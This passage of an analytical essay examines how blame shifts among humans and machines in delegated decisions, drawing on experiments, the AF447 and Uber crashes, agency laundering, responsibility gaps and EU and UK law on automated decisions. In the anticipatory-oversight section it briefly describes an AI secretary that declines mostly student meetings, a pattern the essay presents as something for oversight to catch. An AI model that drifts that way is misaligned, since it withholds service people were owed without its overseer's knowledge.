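In a second version, the intermediary only pressed a button that made the computer pick one of the two unfair splits. The amount receivers took from the intermediary barely rose, from $1.06 to $1.20. This version had only 32 receivers, so the contrast is tentative. It suggests that people blame an intermediary for having some choice, even when none of the options would have prevented the harm.

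The collections officer in the benefits chain similarly has a say only over the instalments. A claimant who cannot afford them may reasonably be angry about their size. If Oexl and Grossman's result carries over, the officer's small amount of discretion could also lead the claimant to blame the officer for the debt itself.

One objection to all these games is that taking money from someone is not the same as blaming them. A receiver might only want to reduce the gap between nine dollars and two. Hill (2015) raised this problem in *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?* and asked people about blame directly. His participants read stories in which a legislature delegated policy to an administrative agency, then rated how blameworthy each was. They blamed the legislature significantly less when it acted through an agency, even one effectively powerless to change the outcome. The participants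 had lost no money, so a wish for revenge or a larger share cannot explain their ratings.

Courts can be harder to distract than the public. *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) illustrates the difference between deciders and implementers with the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. A US judge assigned 67% of the fault to BP, which made the final decisions. (The paper says Halliburton got 30%, but that share went to Transocean, which owned the rig, and Halliburton got 3%.) The judge had heard weeks of evidence about who controlled what, which members of the public rarely hear.

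### Delegating to a machine

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) compared delegation to a person with delegation to an algorithm. In the experiment, 149 people at a German university solved logic puzzles, knowing that a wrong answer could cost another participant a bonus. Each then chose whether to use their own answers or an agent's. For about half of them the agent was another participant, and for the rest it was an algorithm with the same error rate as the people in the room. The person whose bonus was at stake could raise or cut the chooser's pay by up to four euros.

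In the algorithm group, people who relied on their own answers got an average of €0.85 after a failure, while those who used the algorithm got €1.30. In the other group, using a person's answers made almost no difference (€0.73 against €0.83). Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people.

Their data support a weaker conclusion. Every average was positive, so using the algorithm brought a larger reward rather than a smaller fine. They tested the 45-cent and 10-cent gaps separately, and only the larger one was statistically significant, which does not establish that the two gaps differ. A rough calculation from their published results suggests that a difference this big between the gaps would arise by chance about one time in five.

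In Zurich, by contrast, the die protected deciders less than a human deputy did, but the two experiments measured different things. Zurich deciders who used the die were gambling with other people's money when they could have guaranteed a fair outcome. In Germany, nobody could guarantee a right answer, and someone who was bad at puzzles had a good reason to use the algorithm. Receivers in Zurich could also punish the deputy, whereas those in Germany could reward or punish only the person who had delegated. A machine may therefore protect its user more when using it looked sensible, as it would for an agency whose fraud model had passed an independent test.

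Studies using written stories also suggest that involving a machine softens people's reactions. Feier and colleagues cite work by Yochanan Bigman and others, who found that people feel less outrage at discrimination by an algorithm than by a person. They also cite Daniel Shank and others, whose participants assigned less fault to people who monitored an AI than to people who acted alone. The second result is more relevant to human relays, and it implies that a caseworker who wrongly confirms a flag might get less blame than one who wrongly accuses a claimant without a score.

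However, participants in Feier's experiment did not seem to exploit the difference. They delegated to the algorithm slightly more often than to a person (56% against 46%), but the gap could easily be due to chance. The best predictor of delegation was how badly people thought they had done on the puzzles.

### Sending someone else with the news

An organisation can make a decision itself and delegate only the announcement. Garofalo and Rott (2018), in *Shifting Blame?*, tested this with 868 people in Spain, in a game much like the one in Zurich. The decider chose how to split 20 euros, and either the decider or a spokesperson then told the receivers. The spokesperson had no say in the split but gained from an unfair one. Whoever announced an unfair split had to pick one of two prepared messages. One expressed regret, and the other said that the sender needed the money and that the receiver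 would have done the same.

When receivers could punish the decider and the spokesperson separately, 45% punished after hearing from the decider and 66% after hearing from a spokesperson, so using a spokesperson made punishment more likely. The decider still lost more on average (€1.58) than the spokesperson did (€1.14), so receivers did not confuse the spokesperson with the person responsible.

Garofalo and Rott attribute the increase to what the message said rather than who delivered it. Spokespersons usually expressed regret, while deciders usually cited need, and 70% of receivers punished after a message of regret, compared with 44% after one citing need. The researchers think receivers saw the regret as an attempt to shift blame. The wording made little difference when receivers had to punish both players equally or not at all, so that neither could shift blame to the other.

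The explanation is plausible but hard to confirm, because the senders chose their own messages. Only eight receivers in the relevant groups got a regretful message from a decider. Among those who heard from a spokesperson, 69% punished after a regretful message and 57% after a plea of need, a difference that could be due to chance. An experiment that assigned the messages at random would separate the two effects.

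These results suggest that the Zurich deciders escaped blame by giving up the decision, and that merely putting someone between themselves and the receivers would not have worked. In the benefits chain, a letter from the collections office saying it is sorry may anger the claimant without protecting anyone from blame.

### Blame within a group

People affected by a group decision have to divide the blame among those who made it. In an experiment that Björn Bartling and others published in 2015, three people voted in turn on whether to split money fairly, and two votes decided the outcome. The recipients punished the pivotal voter, whose vote secured the unfair split, more than anyone else.

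*Responsibility Attribution Under Institutional Variation* (Kraus, 2026) reports a modified version of the experiment, with 270 people in Hamburg, that found a different order of punishment. Receivers took an average of 2.30 points from the first person to vote for the unfair split and 1.82 from the pivotal voter. The change was clearest in groups where the first voter chose fairly and the other two did not. In the original experiment, the second voter lost 1.83 points and the third, who was pivotal, lost 2.33. In Hamburg, the second lost 2.64 and the third 1.58.

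Kraus changed several things at once. One option was already selected on the screen when people voted, and in some sessions those with better school grades got the deciding roles. Neither change clearly explains the result. Receivers also reacted to votes that had taken place, whereas in the original study they said in advance what they would do in every possible case. Perhaps people pay more attention to who started something when it has really happened to them. Being pivotal still mattered in Hamburg, adding about one point of punishment when Kraus accounted for the other motives, so the study weakens the original finding but does not overturn it.

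In the benefits chain, the caseworker and the team leader are both pivotal when they approve a debt, so a claimant can't use that to decide whom to blame more. The claimant could instead blame the caseworker more for acting first. But nobody in these experiments voted after a machine had made a recommendation, so a claimant might see the model as the first to act.

Harming someone together can also reduce each person's share of the blame. Keshmirian, Hemmatian and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion of punishment in collective norm violations*, gave 1,002 Americans short stories about people who acted alone or in a group of three. In one, Stacey knowingly straps Kate into a faulty climbing harness and tells her to go first, and Kate falls to her death. In the group version, Stacey does this with two friends. Participants wanted less punishment for each member of a group than for someone who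 acted alone, whether the death was deliberate or accidental. Acting in a group made no difference to the punishment they wanted when a murder attempt failed.

Keshmirian and colleagues infer that people discount each member's contribution to the harm, because the discount disappears when there is no harm to divide. Even so, three people who each receive slightly less punishment receive more in total than one person would. The members of these groups all did the same thing at the same time, whereas the people in a chain do different jobs and often never meet.

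### Moral crumple zones

So far, most of the blame has moved away from people with power over the outcome. When a machine is involved, the blame may land on a human operator, who becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

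One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measured the Airbus A330's airspeed. Without reliable readings, the autopilot switched itself off, and two co-pilots had to fly by hand, at night and at high altitude, while the captain was resting. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The aircraft fell for more than three minutes, and the crew never recognised that it had stalled.

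The pilot's action was wrong, and the crew could have recovered by lowering the nose early enough, so news coverage focused on pilot error. But automation had contributed to the error. Pilots of such aircraft had little practice flying by hand at cruising height because the autopilot normally did it, and the autopilot returned control to them when the instruments were least reliable. The stall warning also stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computer rejected the data. It started again when the pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action set off the alarm.

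Elish argues that operators in such cases had limited control over a system that other people had designed, and that the public focuses on them because they were the last people to touch it. Their mistake is also easier to describe than the design of a warning system, which takes a long report to explain. She does not argue that the operators are innocent.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Uber's software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash but failed to classify her correctly, and the company had set the car's built-in emergency braking to stay off while the software was driving. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. Vasquez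 could have prevented the death by watching the road, but was also the only person convicted, in a job that consisted of catching the software's mistakes.

Blame can also fall on people with no connection to the harm. Feier and colleagues note that after Herzberg's death, people in Arizona attacked other self-driving cars and harassed their passengers.

Edmond Awad and others found a similar pattern in an experiment, reported in *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020). They asked people about imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. If only one of them made a mistake, participants put more blame on whichever one it was. If both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. A caseworker who confirms a wrong fraud score is in the second situation, because both the scoring system and the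 caseworker made a mistake.

Bartling and Fischbacher's measure shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose caseworkers confirm 90% of the 2,000 flags and team leaders sign everything. Before the model runs, a claimant has a 1.8% chance of losing money (1,800 out of 100,000). A flag raises this to 90%, and the caseworker's confirmation raises it to 100%. The flag accounts for about nine-tenths of the increase and the caseworker for one-tenth. But the measure assigns responsibility only to people, and many people do the same. If observers leave out the model and do not think of the managers who chose it, the caseworker gets all the blame despite accounting for only a tenth of the increase.

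This can be true even though Shank found that people who monitor an AI get less blame than people who act alone, because the two findings involve different comparisons. A caseworker may get less blame than a colleague who made the same mistake without a model, but still get far more than their share of control justifies.

### What an organisation gains by delegating

The Zurich game shows that the way people punish can give others a reason to delegate. When receivers could not punish, only 17% of deciders delegated the choice, since a decider who wanted nine points could simply take them. The share was 56% when receivers could punish.

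The payoffs explain why. Deciders who chose the unfair split themselves kept 9 − 4.27 = 4.73 points on average, slightly less than the 4.8 they kept by being fair. Those who delegated could expect:

0.4 × (9 − 1.31) + 0.6 × (5 − 0.24) ≈ 5.93

The first part covers the 40% of deputies who chose unfairly, and the second covers the 60% who chose fairly. Receivers took 1.31 points from a decider whose deputy chose unfairly. To make delegating no more profitable than choosing fairly, they would have had to take about 4.1, nearly as many as they took from deciders who made the unfair choice themselves.

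A benefits agency that wants to recover more money could apply the same logic without anyone planning to deceive the public. It could set a high target, buy a model that flags many claims, and leave the final decision to a junior caseworker. The caseworker's name would be on the file, so any wrong finding would be attributed to them. Philosophers call a related practice agency laundering.

The people who take such jobs may not see the risk. The intermediaries whom Oexl and Grossman asked expected delegation to raise their losses by 37 cents on average, about half the actual increase of 77 cents. People who regularly took the blame for others would presumably notice and ask for higher pay. Oexl and Grossman suggest that a shrewd manager would look for someone who is hard to punish, such as an outside consultant. Software is even harder to punish and doesn't need to be compensated for taking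 the blame.

The incentive is limited, however, because the person who receives a delegated decision may decide differently, as 60% of the Zurich deputies did. An agency can avoid this risk by restricting what its caseworkers may do, but that also seems to reduce its protection from blame. Deciders whose deputies could choose freely avoided about 70% of the punishment, while those whose intermediaries had no fair option avoided about 26%. The two experiments used different people and stakes, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that an organisation cannot keep full control and also avoid most of the blame.

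Some people also dislike delegating unfair choices. A third of Oexl and Grossman's deciders chose an unfair split themselves, although delegating would have cost them less. The researchers suspect that these deciders felt it was wrong to use someone else for this.

The public is also harder to mislead when it can see who is in control. *Public Responsibility Attribution in the European Union* describes a study of media coverage of two disputed EU policies, one from the financial crisis and one from the migration crisis. Governments received a smaller share of the blame when they had delegated to independent bodies than when they controlled the body. *Citizens’ Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure* (James, Jilke and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment on badly maintained roads in England, in which telling people that a private firm managed the work did not reduce the blame they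 gave to local politicians. Residents probably assume that the council chose the contractor and can replace it. By the same reasoning, an agency might gain little from blaming its software vendor and more from blaming a caseworker who appears to have decided freely.

Investigators can eventually correct the first impression of who was to blame. The royal commission on Robodebt criticised the head of the department by name, but it reported more than three years after the department had stopped relying on averages alone.

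## Whether anyone remains morally responsible

If the collections officer gets too much blame for the 900-euro debt, someone else may deserve more of it, or nobody may deserve any. Some philosophers argue that AI makes it more common for nobody to deserve blame. Others reply that the responsible people are still there but are harder to identify.

### Control and knowledge

On the usual view, people are morally responsible for a harm only if they controlled what they did and were in a position to know what they were doing. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, explains how automation threatens both conditions. If a bank's software decides on loans by itself, no person controls the decision on a particular loan. If nobody understands how the software works, nobody can predict the decision. A human relay meets both conditions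 only if they could have stopped the decision and had a fair chance of seeing that it was wrong.

| Person in the benefits chain | Control over a wrong debt | Knowledge of the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Can report a faulty list | Sees only claim numbers and scores |
| Caseworker | Can clear the claimant | Can find the doubled wage entry, given time to read the file |
| Team leader | Can withhold a signature | Sees names and sums, but could ask for a file |
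| Collections officer | Can change only the instalments | Learns of the mistake only if the claimant explains it |
| Manager | Can change the staff's workload or stop using the model | Can find out that three flags in ten are wrong, but not which ones |

The caseworker comes closest to meeting both conditions in a single case, but only with enough time to read the file. Suppose the manager allows ten hours of staff time a month for the 2,000 flags, and reading a file properly takes ten minutes. Caseworkers could read only 60 files and would have to decide the other 1,940 from the score. They would keep formal control but lose most of the knowledge that makes it useful.

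### The problem of many hands

When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say which of them is responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He argued for judging each person's own contribution, and rejected the two usual solutions of holding the people at the top responsible or holding everyone responsible collectively.

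In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson holds officials responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He argues that the usual excuses, such as "someone else would have done it", are weaker than they look. If that excused one official, it would also excuse every possible replacement, and nobody would be responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been present. A team leader who signs a batch that three colleagues would also have signed still helps cause the resulting debts.

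Ignorance is no excuse if it is deliberate or negligent. Officials can be responsible for a mistake they didn't foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. A team leader who signs sixty cases in ten minutes without noticing the doubled wage entry still knows that nobody can check cases at that speed.

Officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they did not choose the options they had. Thompson thinks this limits what we can blame them for but does not remove their responsibility. The caseworker, who can't create more time, can still tell the manager that 18 seconds is too short.

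He also recommends describing outcomes precisely. It may be impossible to name one person responsible for "the wrong debts", but one person clearly approved sixty debts without reading any of the files. The philosophers Braham and van Hees make a related distinction between a responsibility void, where no individual is responsible for an outcome, and fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of it. Responsibility in the benefits chain is mostly fragmented. The manager answers for the pace, the caseworker for the finding and the collections officer for the size of the instalments.

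Thompson admits that these fragments may not add up to the whole harm. He proposes giving named people the continuing job of finding and correcting flaws in the organisation, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they fail. These overseers should be independent and well informed, but the two qualities are hard to combine because the people who know an organisation best often have friends in it. In the Robodebt scheme, an overseer with this duty would have had to act on the front-line staff's warnings.

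Investigators often avoid naming individuals. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately blamed no individuals, and one of its co-chairs later said that a list of culprits would have broken up the commission. Thompson thinks the decision was understandable but had serious drawbacks, because a report that neglects individual responsibility is a poor guide for future officials.

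### Responsibility gaps

Thompson's approach assumes that somebody could have known better. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues that this may be false for learning machines. Traditionally, the operator is responsible for a machine that works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. But a learning machine changes its own rules during use, so neither can predict what it will do. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing a costly missed meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift was learning as intended, and that learning by trial and error necessarily involves errors.

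Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. If such a weapon commits a war crime, the programmers could not have predicted its choice, the commander did not make it, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow thought a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths it causes, and concluded that using these weapons would be wrong.

Matthias also considers whether a human expert could verify a machine's output and take responsibility for it. His example is software that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. He dismisses the idea because nobody would need the machine if an expert were available wherever it was used. His objection does not apply to the benefits chain, where the model is meant to choose which 2% of claims people should read. An agency could easily need the model and still have time to check the claims it flags.

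Critics of the gap argument reply that negligence and recklessness cover most of these cases. People are reckless if they knowingly take an unjustified risk, and negligent if they overlook a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Neither requires predicting the particular error. A manager who knows that three flags in ten are wrong and still allows only 18 seconds per file is reckless, and one who never measured the error rate is negligent.

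Defenders of the gap can point to a case in which everyone was careful. Suppose the fraud model keeps learning from caseworkers' findings. A payroll company changes its file format, and the model starts to treat the new format as a sign of fraud. The caseworkers read every file, but the new format makes ordinary payments look like hidden income. The agency finds the fault in its monthly audit after three weeks, and by then 20 people have wrongly lost money. If the testing was reasonable and the model does more good than harm, it is hard to say that anyone deserves blame.

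This seems to be a real but small gap. It closes once the audit or a few complaints reveal the error, because anyone who carries on as before is then to blame. It also resembles ordinary accidents that are nobody's fault. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be split into epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. Separating problems of knowledge from problems of control is useful here because more time would help a caseworker who can't see the mistake but not a collections officer who has no power to correct it.

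### Agency laundering

Sometimes there is a responsible person, but the process hides them. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, compare this to money laundering, in which criminals mix illegal cash with honest income. Someone launders their agency if they meet five conditions:

1. They are morally responsible for some matter.
2. They ensure that another person, process or thing helps cause what happens.
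3. They suggest that this intermediary has morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. By doing so, they obscure how far they caused the result themselves.
5. They therefore fail to account properly for something they are responsible for.

Their simplest example is a university department chair who wants to abolish a subject. The chair appoints a committee of people known to oppose the subject and tells the angry teachers that the committee decided. Another chair might hand the decision to an ordinary committee out of a commitment to democratic government. Even though this chair expects the same vote, the delegation is honest because the stated reason for involving the committee is the real one.

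Rubel and colleagues argue that Houston's school district laundered its responsibility for dismissing teachers. The district used EVAAS, which scored teachers by their pupils' test results. The scores depended on each other so heavily that correcting one meant recalculating them all. The district defended EVAAS as a reliable measure of pupils' progress, but measuring progress is different from measuring a teacher's contribution to it. In 2014 the American Statistical Association noted that most studies find teachers have only a small effect on such test scores. The district therefore probably gave a false explanation to the teachers it dismissed as "ineffective".

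Rubel and colleagues point out that a human relay can serve the same purpose as software. If the benefits agency tells claimants that a trained caseworker examined their case, it attributes careful judgement to someone who had 18 seconds to review it. The claimant will then ask the caseworker for reasons, when the more important question is why the manager chose that pace. The agency could honestly make the same statement if the caseworker had ten minutes and real authority over the finding.

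Rubel and colleagues' example of a court avoiding laundering is less convincing. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a defendant's risk score from the program COMPAS only if independent factors supported the sentence. Rubel and colleagues think this keeps the judge responsible. But a judge may find supporting reasons only after seeing the score, and they concede that the trial judge may have done so.

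They leave open whether laundering has to be intentional. A manager who believes that 18 seconds is enough would mislead claimants without meaning to, which seems less blameworthy but leaves the claimants just as misinformed. They also warn that claiming a responsibility gap can itself be laundering. For example, a company might sell a learning robot without testing whether it could knock over a toddler, then say that nobody could have predicted the injury.

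### Ethics sinks

In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson use the term "ethics sinks" for arrangements that let responsibility dissipate when AI enters a bureaucracy. They trace these sinks to design choices, not to AI itself. For example, an agency can choose whether its software records who changed a score and why. The belief that AI is inevitably opaque can be self-fulfilling, because an agency that holds it may buy a system without such records.

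On their account, officials ordinarily give up some discretion and follow the rules, and in return they carry little or no blame for decisions that comply with those rules. This is fair only if somebody above them takes responsibility for the rules. In the benefits chain, the caseworker has accepted the pace the manager set. If the manager then blames the caseworker for a missed error, the caseworker has given up discretion without being protected from blame.

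Schmitz and Bryson are right that most losses of responsibility are avoidable, but they go slightly too far in wanting to make any design that permits an ethics sink evidently negligent. Good records would show what happened after the payroll company changed its format, but if everyone had taken reasonable care, there would be no culprit to find.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that a person in the loop is not enough for such control, because that person may lack the information, options or mental capacity to respond properly. They propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

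Tracking requires a system, including the people who operate it, to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the facts that bear on them, so that its behaviour would change if they did. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting the snow that appeared in most of the wolf photos, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A fraud model could similarly score well by flagging people with several short jobs, yet wrongly flag honest seasonal workers such as fruit pickers.

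Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Responsibility can trace back to an earlier choice, as with a drunk driver who was no longer in control when the car crashed but had chosen to drink. Users have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers must make that check possible.

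With 18 seconds per case, the chain fails the tracking condition if the relevant reason is that innocent people should keep their money. For the 1,940 files that nobody reads, a given score leads to the same finding whether or not the claimant committed fraud. It is less clear whether the chain fails the tracing condition. A caseworker who knows the model's error rate and expects claimants to resent the findings may satisfy it, even without knowing which findings are wrong. That caseworker is responsible for continuing without protest, but much less responsible for each missed error.

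Whether the manager is culpable depends on what the manager knows and wants. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful control and still serve bad ends, as when a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack. If a manager wants high recoveries and knows that the pace rules out checking, the chain does what the manager intends. Both conditions are then met, and the manager is culpable.

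Suppose the manager overestimates what staff can check in 18 seconds, while the vendor knows the model's weaknesses but assumes that the agency reviews every flag carefully. Nobody both understands the system's limits and accepts responsibility for the results. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would call this a responsibility gap. Under Thompson's test of negligence, however, the manager would still be responsible, because he or she could have discovered the problem by trying to review ten files at that speed.

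### Anticipatory oversight

Reviewing individual decisions becomes harder when AI agents carry out long series of actions by themselves. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, point out that approving every action would defeat the purpose of using an agent, while reviewing only the overall results may come too late. They recommend that the person in charge also write a "normative agenda" in advance, covering the agent's purposes, what it may do, what it must consider and when it must hand a decision to a human. This person then inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda.

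For example, an AI secretary declines meetings for the head of a research group. Each refusal is reasonable, but over a week most of the declined meetings are with students who need supervision. The head can correct this only by looking at the pattern and adding the commitment to students to the agenda. A benefits manager could likewise discover that wrong debts are assigned mainly to seasonal workers, which a caseworker reading one file at a time might never notice.

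Baum and colleagues argue that the person in charge is answerable for harm within their role even if they did nothing wrong. Being answerable means having to explain one's reasons to the people affected, and it leads to blame only if the person can neither justify nor excuse what happened. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that someone who could not have foreseen a harm had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. Baum and colleagues reply that the person had an earlier opportunity, when deciding what precautions to take.

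They also deny that responsibility is a fixed quantity that people divide among themselves. A manager and a vendor can each owe a full explanation for the same debt. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. This only partly answers the gap argument, because the 20 people who lost money after the payroll change would get an explanation but still have nobody to blame. That may well be right if nobody was at fault.

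Baum and colleagues analyze the responsibility of one person in charge of one or more agents and leave out shared oversight, so their analysis fits the manager better than the whole benefits chain. They acknowledge that agendas and inspections could become a ritual. Inspection also takes time, and a manager who allows 18 seconds for a file may not allow much more for studying patterns.

### Whether compensation is enough

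Perhaps it doesn't matter much if individual responsibility weakens, as long as the organisation answers for the harm and compensates the victims. An organisation can pay a fine whether or not it counts as a moral agent. Matthias notes that society already shares the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, for instance through taxes and insurance. Supporters of holding only the organisation responsible say this avoids blaming individuals unfairly and targets the party best able to pay and to reform.

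Champagne argues in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that a responsibility gap, like a calamity, is undesirable by its nature. That is true, but people may reasonably accept such a gap to avoid something worse, such as leaving a useful medical system unused.

Thompson objects on more practical grounds. He accepts that organisations should pay, but not that they alone should be held responsible, because individuals still have to carry out the reforms and need a reason to act responsibly. Suppose the benefits agency wrongly takes 900 euros from each of 600 people, and 120 of them appeal. If it refunds those 120 and adds 500 euros each, it pays out 168,000 euros and is still 372,000 euros better off. Compensation is therefore adequate only if someone has the job of finding the victims who did not appeal.

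Money also can't provide everything people may want from a decision. Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) that someone who receives a life sentence, or whose insurer refuses to pay for life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from a person who appreciates what is at stake, even if the AI's decision is correct. A person who confirms the AI's decision in 18 seconds wouldn't meet that standard. The argument is strong for such serious cases but weaker for a small debt, where many claimants would probably prefer a correct automatic decision to a wrong human one.

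The Blog of the APA suggests people can take responsibility without being at fault, as parents do when their child misbehaves. Developers and staff at the institution using a system would explain its decisions, apologise for mistakes and put them right. This gives victims more than money without pretending somebody deserves punishment.

### Where responsibility remains

The analyst and the collections officer have the best excuse, because they normally lack both the evidence and the power to change a finding. They lose part of that excuse when they learn of evidence of an error. An officer who hears about doubled wage entries from five claimants and tells nobody is responsible for failing to report them.

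The team leader has a weaker excuse, because Thompson's argument about negligent ignorance applies to anyone who signs without asking for evidence they could get. A caseworker with ten minutes and the full file is responsible for a careless finding, but one with 18 seconds is responsible mainly for failing to object, and is less responsible for that if they would have been fired for objecting.

The manager bears most of the responsibility for the fast chain, having chosen the pace and been able to measure its effects. Presenting the caseworkers' confirmations as careful review is a separate wrong. The vendor shares the responsibility if it concealed weaknesses in the model. The gap argument holds only for errors like the payroll change, and only until someone could reasonably have found them. Nobody deserves blame for such errors before then, but the manager still owes the 20 claimants an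 explanation and their money back.

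## What the law requires of the person in the chain

Many laws on automated decisions give the people affected stronger rights if no human took part. An organisation can therefore avoid some of its duties by putting someone in the chain, so courts and regulators have had to decide how much that person must do. These laws are seldom designed to establish who deserves blame.

### The incentive to add a human

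Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. It must then provide safeguards, which normally let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

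*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, points out that the law's restriction on "solely" automated decisions gives organisations a reason to design processes with a significant human element. That is a good result if the human does real work, but involving a human in name only costs organisations much less.

Suppose the benefits agency can handle its 2,000 monthly flags in three ways. It could admit that the model decides and offer claimants the safeguards, which would take 300 hours of staff time if 600 claimants contest the result and each case takes half an hour. It could have caseworkers spend ten minutes on every file, which would take about 333 hours. Or it could allow 18 seconds per file and tell claimants that a human made the decision, which would take ten hours. If the law accepts 18 seconds as human involvement, the agency saves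 at least 290 hours a month by choosing the option that protects claimants least.

Data protection authorities anticipated this problem. Shoosmiths quotes European guidelines under which human involvement must be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture", and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes early British advice that reviewers should not "routinely" apply a system's recommendation. It is difficult for an outsider to tell whether a review meets these standards.

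### When the score is already the decision

The SCHUFA case began when a bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor credit score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

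The court wanted to close a loophole. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not get an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would deny making a decision and the bank would not know how the score worked. In a 2025 case about another credit-scoring company, the court added that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a bare formula is not enough.

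The court did not say what percentage would count as drawing strongly on a score. In the benefits chain, a high confirmation rate alone would prove little, since correct flags should be confirmed. But 600 of the 2,000 flags are wrong, so careful caseworkers would confirm about 70%. If they confirm 90%, or 1,800 flags, at least 400 of the resulting debts must be wrong. A claimant who obtained the error rate and the confirmation rate would have good evidence that the score was determining the outcomes.

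The ruling fits the benefits chain best if an outside vendor calculates the scores independently and sells them to the agency. The vendor might then be making automated decisions itself, in which case it would owe claimants an explanation. If the agency runs the model, it is responsible for both the score and the confirmation, and the open question is whether the caseworker's role counts as human involvement.

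### Proving that someone reviewed the case

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to deactivate several drivers' accounts over suspected fraud was little more than symbolic. A lower court had accepted Uber's assurance that a specialist team reviewed such cases. But Uber had not explained what qualifications and knowledge its reviewers had, and nobody had discussed the accusations with the drivers in person.

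This approach helps the people affected because they can rarely see what happened inside the organization. If the agency wanted to rely on its caseworkers, it would have to show what they knew, what they read and whether they heard from the claimant, and a caseworker's initials on a file would not be enough. The agency's own workload figures of 18 seconds per case would count against it.

Austrian judges took a more favourable view of the controls around an algorithm that the country's employment service used to assess jobseekers. Shoosmiths lists the features that weighed against treating the process as solely automated: training advisers to make independent assessments, routinely examining results, keeping records, discussing outcomes with jobseekers, moderating decisions and offering an independent review. An agency can write most of these into a manual. Poland's employment service also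 gave its advisers the authority to override an algorithm, but they seldom had the time or encouragement to use it. Evidence of what staff do should therefore carry more weight than the instructions they are given.

The Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for fully automated decisions about drivers. The case grew out of a complaint involving 171 French drivers (Hennis, 2026, *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*). Uber's software temporarily blocked accounts when it detected suspected fraud, and permanently closed some when ratings stayed low. The authority found that Uber committed a separate breach by not telling drivers that software was making these decisions. Uber is appealing, and says people are now involved and drivers can challenge a deactivation.

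Hennis concludes that a contract cannot move the human involvement to the company that built the software, because Article 22 places the duty on the organisation that decides something about a person. A vendor's certificate might show that the fraud model is accurate, but not that anyone at the agency read a claimant's file. After SCHUFA, however, a supplier can have duties of its own.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

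The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, as the benefits agency's fraud score does.

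Organisations may now make significant decisions by machine alone using most kinds of data, provided they tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. These safeguards have applied since 5 February 2026, according to *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026). Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, such as health records, so an agency that assesses disability benefits would have less freedom to automate decisions than one that compares wage records. The EU has not loosened its rules in this way, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*.

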